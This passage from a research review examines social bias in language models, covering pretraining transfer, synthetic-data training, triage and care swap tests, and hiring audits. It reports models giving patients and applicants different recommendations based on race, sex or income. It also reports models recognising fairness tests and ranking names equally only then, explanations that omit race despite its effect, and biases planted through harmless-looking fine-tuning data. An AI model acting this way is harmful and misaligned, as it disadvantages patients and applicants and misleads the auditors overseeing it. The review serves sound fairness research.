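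All four models had already been through instruction fine-tuning, so Sivakumar and colleagues compared two of them with their base versions. The correlation between versions was 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon, while the average bias fell from 40.87 to 34.06 for Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 for Falcon. This is compatible with the finding of Gadhia and colleagues that fine-tuning made the OLMo 3 models much more likely to write about women workers, because a model can become more likely to write about women in every occupation without changing how the occupations rank.

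There is less evidence for characteristics other than gender. The team tested only Llama 3 8B, using BBQ-lite, whose questions invite stereotyped answers, such as whether a well-dressed or a casually dressed party guest was rude. They used a different score than for gender, but again the same one before and after prompting. The lowest correlations were 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. The paper includes only characteristics with statistically significant results, which may make transfer look more consistent than it is. The age correlation also came from just two groups, old and not old, with five runs each. If the runs vary little, two clusters of points will always give a correlation close to 1 or −1, so 0.98 mainly shows that the bias kept its direction.

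Sivakumar and colleagues say they found correlations and make no claim about cause. High correlations are also unsurprising, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights and both tests used the same sentences. The study doesn't show that a model's bias on WinoBias predicts its bias in other tasks, such as sorting insurance claims.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* provides better evidence about cause. Models in the study kept the biases of their pretraining after their instruction data was swapped. The researchers trained each combination of model and data from three random starts and scored the results on 32 biases. However, most of these were reasoning biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

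### Image models attached to a language model

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) found no clear transfer of bias from CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, to larger systems built on it. Developers often use CLIP as the visual part of such systems. Ramos and colleagues chose ten versions of CLIP with similar accuracy but different amounts of bias. They connected each to the same language model, Phi-3, through a small network, and trained only that network, using the same data each time. The finished systems answered questions about images and wrote captions for them.

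Ramos and colleagues ran 28 comparisons between a bias in CLIP and a bias in the finished systems. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. They attribute this to training, which adapts every version of CLIP to the same fixed language model and so makes the versions alike. The average similarity between the versions rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. They conclude that pretraining bias becomes "largely irrelevant" to bias in the later task.

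Ten models are too few to support that conclusion. With a sample that small, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test would miss a real correlation of 0.43 or 0.59, like those in RoBERTa, more than half the time.

In the Apple study, Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within a model, whereas Ramos and colleagues asked whether the more biased versions of CLIP led to the more biased systems. If all ten systems mistook women doctors for nurses equally often, every system would be biased, but knowing which CLIP a system used would not help to predict its bias. The shared bias could come from Phi-3 or from the data used to connect it to CLIP.

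The version of CLIP with the fourth-lowest gender bias over all the images had the highest gender bias on images containing guitars, so a low overall bias score from a supplier doesn't guarantee low bias on a particular kind of image.

### Corrections made before fine-tuning

Researchers can also remove a bias from a base model and check whether the removal affects later versions. In *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B to give less probability to stereotyped sentences and more to sentences that contradict the stereotype. They stored the correction as a small, separate set of weight changes that they could load into the instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

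Liu, Liu and colleagues mainly measure bias as the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, so 50 is neutral. The borrowed correction reduced this from 65.2 to 53.6 in the instruction-tuned Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 in the instruction-tuned Llama, with little loss of general language ability. They infer that these biases become fixed during pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning cannot change them. They add that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model will be "essentially unbiased" too.

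The experiment doesn't establish that last claim. The researchers added the correction after instruction tuning, and did not fine-tune a corrected base model to see whether the bias came back. An instruction-tuned model shares most of its structure with its base model, so a correction might work in both regardless of where the bias came from. A biased model can also score 50 if it prefers the stereotype about one group and its opposite about another.

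In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025) reduced gender stereotypes in Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3 before using the models to classify people by credit risk, employment and income. They gave the models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, and adjusted the weights until the answers "women" and "men" had more equal probabilities. When they fine-tuned a model for one of the classification tasks, they picked the most accurate version without considering fairness. In most settings the corrected models treated men and women more equally, but larger reductions in stereotyping did not reliably lead to larger improvements in fairness.

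This is more encouraging than the RoBERTa result. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and methods of correction, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

### Training on machine-generated text

Companies that lack enough training examples increasingly have a model write them. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how this affects bias, using Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model. They first trained it on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. They then gave the model the opening words of each biography, had it write the rest, and trained it on the results. They did this five times. In one version they kept training the latest model, and in another they restarted the training each round.

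The gender gap is the average, across professions, of the squared difference between men's and women's true positive rates, so the figures below are not percentage points. The last column is the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| | Gender gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| After training on human text | 13.18 | 42.1% |
| Five rounds, continuing with the latest model | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Five rounds, restarting each time | 17.92 | 39.1% |

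When the training was repeated with human text only, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13. The generated text strengthened existing associations, such as nurses with women and professors with men.

Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual signs of damage appear. Among other evidence, they cite an improvement in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 16.07 to 10.55. But they calculated it on each round's training data, which after the first stage was mostly the model's own writing and probably easier to predict. The MMLU score also fell noticeably. The version that restarted each time supports their argument better, since its gap grew by more than a third while its MMLU score fell by only three points.

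The method of generating text also affects the gap. When the model wrote new biographies after seeing three samples, and training continued from round to round, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round and then fell to 13.45. The drop was not an improvement, because by then the model did no better on MMLU than guessing.

Larger models can also pick up bias from generated text. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that models with 7 to 32 billion weights picked up targeted social biases from fine-tuning data that looked harmless, even as the models seemed to improve.

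### What a company can infer

The results for Llama, Falcon and Mistral are the most relevant to a company that only writes prompts. It should expect the model's existing pattern of bias to persist, and measure how large the bias is in its own task. For example, a bank that uses a model to sort complaints by urgency could change only the customer's name in a few hundred letters and count how often the rating changes.

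The RoBERTa experiments suggest that a company fine-tuning a classifier on many labelled examples should check those examples for bias first, though balancing them may not be enough. If the company has few examples, bias in the supplier's model may matter more. Ramos and colleagues cite work on image models by Wang and Russakovsky, who found that pretraining bias affected the final model only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased.

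If the finished system is biased, the company can look for the source by fine-tuning a second base model, from another supplier, on the same data. A similar gap in both models would suggest that the bias comes from the company's data, though it could also come from pretraining, since the two suppliers may have used much the same text. A large difference between the models' gaps would suggest that the bias comes from the base models, provided the difference is bigger than that between repeated runs of the same model. Companies that train on generated text should make the same measurements after every round and keep a set of human-written cases for testing.

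These checks stop being valid when the supplier replaces its model. The largest model in these experiments, Llama 3 70B, dates from 2024, and some newer models favour job applicants from groups that older ones disadvantaged.

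## Controlled tests of language models on patient cases

A model that associates nurses with women in a pronoun test may still treat men and women with chest pain alike. To check, researchers give the model the same patient case twice, changing only the description of who the patient is. Many of these swap tests concern triage, in which emergency staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. Several use the Emergency Severity Index, an American scale that runs from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent).

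### How a swap test works

The researcher starts with a written case that gives the patient's complaint, history and measurements, then makes copies that differ by a word or two. In one test, "A 47-year-old male presents" became "A 47-year-old Black male presents" in one copy and "A 47-year-old White male presents" in another. A copy without such a label often serves as a control. The model receives each copy separately and answers the same question in a fixed format, such as a number from 1 to 5. The researcher compares the answers case by case.

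A model's output is usually partly random, so its answer can change even when the case hasn't. Researchers therefore use many cases, run each one several times and look at the direction of the changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs receive different answers. Chance could explain all of these differences if one group is rated more urgent in 50 of them and the other group in the other 50, but it is a poor explanation for a split of 80 to 20.

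In a swap test, the copies of a case differ only in the label describing the patient, so a consistent difference in the model's answers must come from that label. Hospital records cannot isolate a label's effect this way because real patients differ in many respects at once.

The test doesn't show which of the two answers was right, or whether the description was clinically relevant. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) assume that triage should not depend on sex or race. They acknowledge that sex can justify a different decision, but the Emergency Severity Index guidelines contain no explicit rule about it. A similar assumption about housing is harder to defend, because a doctor may have good reason to admit a homeless patient with pneumonia who would otherwise recover on the street.

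A swap test also doesn't measure harm, since no real patient receives the advice and a clinician might reject it. It misses any bias that doesn't depend on the description, such as the averaging problem, in which a model predicts the same risk for two groups whose real risks differ. Real records may reveal race or class through a name or an address, and a model may respond differently to those than to an explicit label.

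### Emergency and clinic cases

In a 2025 Nature Medicine paper, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, reported one of the largest swap tests. They gave nine language models, including GPT-4o, 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

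UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that language models more often recommended urgent care, an invasive procedure or a mental health assessment for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further tests for those with low incomes.

Omar's team also compared the models with physicians, which gives some idea of which answers were wrong. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated.

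*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement on GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, regardless of the patient's symptoms, whereas GPT-4o had done so in 41 to 73 per cent of cases for comparable groups. GPT-5 also rated cases as more urgent for several marginalised groups but recommended advanced testing less often.

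The pattern in mental health referrals also appears in gastroenterology. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, gave ten models 100 cases of digestive complaints, each in 33 versions with a sociodemographic label and one without. The odds of a mental health referral were 63 per cent higher for patients labelled as homeless and Black than for unlabelled patients, and 49 per cent higher for patients labelled as having a low income. If 20 per cent of unlabelled patients were referred, about 29 and 27 per cent of these two groups would be. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the cases, so they may contain biases of their own, although two gastroenterologists reviewed them. The analysis pooled the ten models, so it doesn't show which ones produced the differences.

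Lee and colleagues used real emergency records to test combinations of sex and race. They made 12 versions of each patient's record and gave them to Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and o3-mini. Changing a patient's sex altered the models' triage decisions, more so in some racial groups than in others. A hospital that tested for sex bias only on cases labelled White might therefore underestimate it.

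Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 960 variations of 60 cases written by clinicians (TechTarget, *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*). Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect on its advice, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*. However, TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52 of true emergencies* (2026) notes that the confidence intervals did not rule out clinically meaningful differences. With 60 cases, researchers could easily miss an effect that changes the advice for one patient in twenty. They did detect a much larger effect when the patient's symptoms were played down, which multiplied the odds of a shift towards less urgent care by 11.7.

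ChatGPT Health is the newest system in the swap tests described here. The GPT-5 results are a reason not to assume that a later model will behave like an earlier one or improve on it.

### Models that decide as a team

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before deciding, in the hope that the group will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether discussion also removes bias. They wrote up 120 cases from real emergency records, each in five versions that labelled the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or gave no label.

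Each team consisted of five copies of one model, all reading the same version of the case. The copies first answered independently and then revised their answers over two rounds of discussion. Finally, the model received the five answers with an instruction to act as the senior doctor and make the decision. The teams had four arrangements:

- every copy read the answers of all the others;
- the copies formed a ring, and each read its two neighbours' answers;
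- the copies formed a chain, and each read only the answer of the one before it;
- one copy acted as a hub that read all the others' answers, while they read only the hub's.

Before any discussion, changing "White" to "Black" altered the triage level in 6.2 to 10.6 per cent of readings, depending on the model. A reading is the median of the five copies' first answers in one run. The table gives the gaps in triage levels, averaged over the four arrangements. For every gap, the Black version was rated more urgent.

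| | Readings changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Gap in final decisions | Gap when told to avoid bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.3% | 80 | 25 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 10.6% | 127 | 26 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma 27B | 8.1% | 93 | 24 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6.2% | 63 | 26 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.6% | 99 | 11 | 0.049 | 0.076 |

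Some of these changes are due to chance. For example, a Qwen3 team gave the White version of one case level 4 in two runs and level 3 in another. But chance should produce about as many changes in each direction, and in total 462 changes made the Black version more urgent, while 112 made the White version more urgent.

Across all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the final decisions differed by an average of 0.044 of a triage level, equivalent to moving 44 of every 1,000 patients up one level because of the label. The models' other errors were much larger. In the 60 cases that Wang and colleagues used to check accuracy, the teams' decisions differed from the level in the hospital's records by about 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. These errors were about the same size for both versions. The recorded levels are also imperfect because, as Lee and colleagues point out, they come from nurses'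 initial assessments.

The gap had the same direction in all 20 combinations. Each combination ran three times, and the model rated the Black version more urgent on average in 57 of the 60 runs, with no gap in the other three. Every run used the same 120 patients, so the 60 results are not independent. In one arrangement, for example, the label changed 14 of Llama's decisions, which could have come from as few as five patients. The agreement among five models is good evidence of the direction of the bias in these cases, but weaker evidence of its size in another hospital.

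The models also rated Hispanic versions as more urgent than White ones in 19 of the 20 combinations, and Asian versions as more urgent than White ones in 18. Their recommendations for tests, scans, admission and pain relief leaned slightly towards the Black version in every model.

Discussion did not reliably reduce the gap between the Black and White versions. The gap was larger than in the first answers in 12 combinations, smaller in seven and unchanged in one. The arrangement with the largest gap differed from model to model, so a hospital could not avoid the problem by choosing a particular arrangement.

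One patient was a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. When the case described him as White, all five copies of Qwen3 chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three copies chose level 2 and two chose level 3, but those two switched to level 2 after reading the others' answers. A doctor who read only one of the two records would see a reasonable decision that all five copies agreed on. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", because the discussion removed the disagreement that might have alerted somebody.

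Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of the patient's sex, using only Qwen3. It made no clear difference to the first answers or the final decisions. During discussion through a hub, however, recommendations for scans changed in ten cases, and all ten changes favoured men. They describe this finding as exploratory because they selected those ten cases for having a change.

### Attempts to remove the gap

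The simplest corrections did not remove the racial gap. Wang and colleagues told the model that made the final decision to ignore race, and in a separate test they removed the race label from the text it read. Neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02 of a triage level in any combination, and some gaps grew. The difference was already present in the triage levels and test orders of the five answers the model combined.

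They then told every copy to recognise stereotypes and set them aside. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations and raised the average from 0.044 to 0.071. Omar's team had more success with GPT-4o, and UCSF reports that prompting reduced its bias in 67 per cent of cases. Because the studies used different models, tasks and measures of bias, we can't tell from them when a prompt will help. A hospital that adds such an instruction has to repeat the swap test to find out whether it reduced bias or increased it.

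Wang and colleagues recommend giving each of the five copies a different version of the same patient's case, one labelled White, another Black, and so on, and basing the final decision on the text without a label. When every copy could read all the others' answers, the gap fell by 67 to 94 per cent. In the chain, where most copies do not receive most of the answers, the gap remained in two models and widened in three.

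Wang and colleagues based these percentages on the difference, after the last round of discussion, between the copy that read the Black version and the copy that read the White version. The percentages don't describe the final decisions, because the mixed team makes one decision for each patient rather than separate ones for the Black and White versions. Copies that read each other's answers tend to agree anyway, and agreement doesn't make the answer correct. In one example from the paper, the copies with the Black and Asian versions began at level 3 and the other three began at level 4, but all five ended at level 3.

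Removing the label from every copy's text achieves the same equality by design, because the team has no label to react to. In the same test, removing the labels changed the average error by less than 0.04 of a level. Wang and colleagues argue that their method would still be useful when other details reveal a patient's race, but they tested only explicit labels.

They also tried a team with one copy of each of the five models, all reading the same version. The gap fell from 0.044 in the first answers to 0.017 in the final decisions, and the team was about as accurate as the best single-model team. This result comes from three runs of one arrangement, so it may not hold up, but it is a reason to doubt the paper's claim that making the bias visible is "the only defense".

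### Care records, diagnoses and invented patients

Bias can also affect how a model describes someone's needs. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics used the care records of 617 older people from a London council. He made a male and a female version of each record and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. If social workers rely on summaries like Gemma's to decide how much help someone gets, a woman could receive less than a man with the same record.

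In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three Chinese models: Qwen-turbo, Baichuan2-turbo and Baidu's Ernie-lite-8k. They made 32 versions of each of 19 teaching cases, one for every combination of the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. They ran each version 25 times on each model, for 45,600 responses in total.

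In 11 of the 19 cases, at least one of these details significantly changed how high the models ranked the diagnosis that experts preferred. Sex did so in eight cases and ethnicity in seven, but no group consistently received worse diagnoses. The pattern was clearer in treatment recommendations. The models recommended pain medication more often for men, and more often referred patients to another hospital if they belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance. Liu, Zheng and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal to treat, but the swap test cannot distinguish a refusal from a referral that gets the patient to a specialist.

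Other studies examine which patients a model invents when nobody specifies them. The researchers count the patients in the output, instead of changing them in the input as in a swap test. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) at Flinders University in Australia tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before giving an answer. They had the models write 36,000 cases of 18 diseases in American patients and compared the results with American health statistics.

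For the median disease, the share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. An earlier study of GPT-4 found an excess of 15 points. That study used somewhat different prompts, so the newer models may not be worse, but the results give no sign that reasoning helped.

A model can produce this error even if its estimates of who has a disease are accurate. Suppose 40 per cent of patients with a disease are Black and no other group is as large. A model that always describes the most typical patient will make every patient Black. Each case is plausible, but a medical student who learned from a hundred of them would get a false idea of who has the disease. Lee and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 made the patient Black in 97 per cent of its cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease.

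The Chinese models also generated unrepresentative patients, but they sometimes erred in opposite directions. Of Ernie's patients with high blood pressure, 79 per cent were male, compared with 42 per cent in national data. For the same disease, 20 per cent of Qwen's patients belonged to ethnic minorities, about twice the true share, while none of Baichuan's did.

### When the patient's circumstances should matter

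In a swap test, the model's answer should usually stay the same when the detail changes. But doctors often need to adapt standard advice to a patient's other illnesses, medicines or living conditions. A model that doesn't account for these makes a contextual error, even if it treats every group alike.

In *LiveMedBench*, Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models' responses to real medical questions match a physician's. They collected 2,756 cases from English and Chinese medical websites where verified physicians had answered, and turned each physician's advice into a list of points for scoring. Responses lose marks for errors, such as recommending a drug that the patient shouldn't take. GPT-5.2 did best of the 38 models, with 39.2 per cent of the available marks.

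Yan and colleagues took the 100 lowest-scoring cases from each of the leading models and had GPT-4.1 classify the errors by cause. Neglect of the patient's circumstances accounted for 35 to 48 per cent of the errors, and applying a guideline too rigidly for another 22 to 32 per cent. Invented facts and gaps in knowledge each accounted for no more than about 8 per cent.

The 35 to 48 per cent figure covers only each model's worst cases, not all its errors, and it depends on another language model's judgment. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave models access to medical references for new cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B's score rose from 8.7 to 15.5 per cent, while GPT-5.2's rose only from 36.8 to 37.2. Missing knowledge therefore seems to matter much more for the weaker model than the classification of errors suggests.

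LiveMedBench doesn't compare groups of patients, so it cannot show whether neglect of circumstances affects some more than others. It does show a risk of deleting personal details to pass a swap test. If the case description omits that a patient is homeless, homelessness cannot change how often the model recommends a scan, but the model also cannot warn that the patient has nowhere to refrigerate insulin.

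### Why the bias often runs towards more urgent care

Omar's team and Wang's team both found a shift towards more urgent care for Black patients. If the models had simply copied the kind of past undertreatment that El Mir and colleagues describe, they should have given these patients less urgent care.

The direction of the bias depends partly on what researchers measure. The findings that richer patients get more scans and that men get more pain medication match familiar inequalities. Frequent mental health referrals may reflect a stereotype about the patient more than better care. Lee and colleagues also cite a study in which models recommended better treatment for White patients than for Black patients with identical clinical details.

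Wang and colleagues point out that more urgent triage can lead to unnecessary tests and admissions, and that it takes staff and beds away from other patients. But most of the models they tested tended to underestimate urgency, so moving a patient up a level because of a label sometimes brought the decision closer to the one in the hospital's records, even though the label was a bad reason for the change.

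Researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations for the shift. Wang and colleagues found that each model's average error differed by no more than 0.034 of a level between the Black and White versions, which suggests that lower accuracy for one group did not cause the shift.

Another possibility is that models treat a minority label as a sign of risk because medical text so often describes diseases as more common in minority groups. Docking and colleagues found some support for this in DeepSeek-R1's intermediate reasoning for 20 patients it invented. The model chose a patient's race using phrases such as "more prevalent in", without citing figures. However, the model was inventing patients rather than deciding how urgently to treat them.

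Wang and colleagues looked for the same kind of reasoning in triage by having Qwen3 and Mistral explain their answers. In 62 of 720 pairs, the team of model copies reached different decisions for the Black and White versions. None of the copies' 1,983 explanations in those pairs mentioned race. The association with risk could still have affected the decisions, since a model's explanation can omit something that affected its answer. A hospital therefore cannot detect the bias by reading the explanations.

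Post-training is a third possible explanation, because developers train models to avoid discrimination and that training might overshoot. Telling the copies to set stereotypes aside pushed most of the teams further in the direction they already leaned, which is consistent with overshooting. But a prompt is not the same as training, and none of these clinical studies compared a model before and after post-training. Researchers could do so by running the same patient cases on each published stage of OLMo 3, as Gadhia and colleagues did with stories about workers. If the base model showed no gap and the later versions did, post-training would be the likely source.

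## Controlled tests of language models on job and loan applications

Economists ran swap tests on employers long before anyone ran them on language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent 4,870 invented résumés to employers who had advertised in Boston and Chicago newspapers. They randomly gave half of the résumés a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh, and half a distinctively Black one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the White-named applicants and 6.45 per cent of the Black-named ones. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. Better credentials raised the rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for White-named applicants, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black-named ones.

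Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment with about 84,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1 per cent of applicants with typically White names and 23.0 per cent of those with typically Black names. Contact rates for men and women did not differ significantly on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

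### Fourteen models and a reversal

Gao, Jiang and Yan adapted this design for language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real American job advertisements, making 24,024 pairs. The applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models read each application separately and answered yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

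GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and just the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. Gao and colleagues describe this as larger than the 1.6-point gap they give for human employers. However, the main figure in the experiment by Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, almost identical to GPT-3.5-turbo's gap.

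Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models.

Gao and colleagues also compared men with women, using 48,048 pairs and 13 of the models. Ten models favoured women, two showed no significant gap, and only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

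| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 for Black names | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap but no significant racial gap, so a company that tested it only for racial bias would have missed the gender bias.

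Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced a bias in its pretraining text, and that post-training later pushed models in the other direction and then towards neutrality. They call their results "consistent with" this explanation, but they did not test it, because they compared finished models, which also differ in pretraining data, size and design. Bone and colleagues compared models before and after post-training and found that it increased bias against older applicants, so post-training does not help every group that employers have disadvantaged.

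The claim that the bias reversed between generations also depends on a single model from 2023. Two of the newer models, both from 2024, gave different results. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B favoured them by an insignificant 0.16. A model's release date is therefore a poor predictor of the size of its bias.

The prompts were also much shorter than a real recruiter's might be. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which realistic hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants.

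### Salaries, scores and summaries

Keita and colleagues took 2,484 public résumés and made 12 versions of each, for men and women in six ethnic groups. They then asked five models, most of them fairly old, for a salary estimate, a list of ten suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model's average salary estimate was about 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

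This result and the finding that newer models favour women could both be right, because a model can recommend more women for interviews and still suggest paying them less. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favoured women in the yes-or-no test, while the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues used estimated higher salaries for men.

However, the male and female versions differed in more than their names. In one example, the woman was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while the man was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore mixed the names and descriptions in 300 résumés and tested four of the models on them. With the same description, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when it described a senior expert with fairness training.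 The male-associated descriptions raised the estimate in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

The results were different for the other outputs. The lists of jobs included only slightly more management roles for men than for women. The recommendations used warmer adjectives for women and more assertive ones for men, but mostly because the models repeated words from the résumés.

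A recruiter might read only a summary of each résumé. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) gave four models invented résumés, varying only the applicant's name on each, and had them write nearly a million summaries. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the applicant suited the job. Changing the name hardly affected the facts. It usually had little effect on the fourth sentence too, but occasionally the difference was large. For one chief executive job, Llama's summary credited the applicant with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, and with "staff management" under a Black man's.

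Two models then scored each applicant's suitability for the job out of 10. They read the résumé, the fourth sentence of the summary, or the whole summary. The table shows how often the scores for two names on the same résumé fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6.

| What the scoring model read | GPT-4o-mini | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% |
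| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the scoring models read the résumés, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence, these differences almost disappeared, but more individual applicants passed or failed because of their names. These changes in outcome no longer favoured particular groups, so they cancelled out in the averages. Comparing only group averages would therefore have made the less stable system look better.

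Much of this instability has little to do with names. When changing the name produced an unusually large difference in the fourth sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also produced one in 72 to 88 per cent of cases. Nghiem and colleagues suggest running each application twice and sending the unstable cases to a person.

Whether a test finds a difference also depends on how close the applicant is to the pass mark. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, adding and removing qualifications. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's original résumé an average of 72.0 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three optional ones, but the model shortlisted every version every time. If changing the name on this résumé had lowered its score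 by 12 points, a test that recorded only whether the model shortlisted the applicant would probably have missed the difference.

A small difference in score can change the outcome near the pass mark. Suppose a model scores the same applicant 71 under one name and 69 under another. With a pass mark of 70, the applicant gets an interview only under the first name, but with a pass mark of 60, the applicant gets one under either name. Roy and colleagues also found that the pass mark that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so companies cannot use the same one for every model.

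### The order of the candidates

When a model compares candidates, their order can affect the result. All four models in the Indian study picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés, the strongest was most likely to be picked when it came last.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) compared the effect of order with the effects of race and gender. They chose their main test before collecting data, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged applications for jobs, credit and urgent medical care. The models rated them from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, and ranked them in groups of four.

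An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this reversal. None of their 36 comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for multiple tests, including the one in hiring, where the models rated applicants with Black-sounding names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale. That difference is in the same direction as in most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested.

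The candidate listed first gained an average of 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ranks vary). The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so order mattered about as much as race or gender, and possibly more.

The first candidate had the advantage in this study, but the last had it in the Indian study, so a company can't correct every model in the same way. It could instead run each comparison several times with the candidates in different orders and combine the results.

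Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models often recognised the test. The models always ranked four applications equal when they differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked what the request was for, the models described 89 per cent of the name tests as checks for fairness or bias, but only 2 per cent of the tests in which the applications also differed in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their conclusions about rankings on these more realistic tests. A company that compared only otherwise identical applications would not learn how the model ranks real candidates.

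In the part of the study that tested reworded instructions, a design mistake put Black names on weaker applications, which made racial bias look large. Black-named applicants scored 0.32 points lower, but the difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared scores on the same applications.

The study's finding of no significant bias is strongest for hiring, where extra data let the researchers rule out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 places for Black names. The lending and medical care tests were less precise and could have missed a penalty more than twice as large. Each of these two tests also used only 12 basic applications.

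### Caste in India

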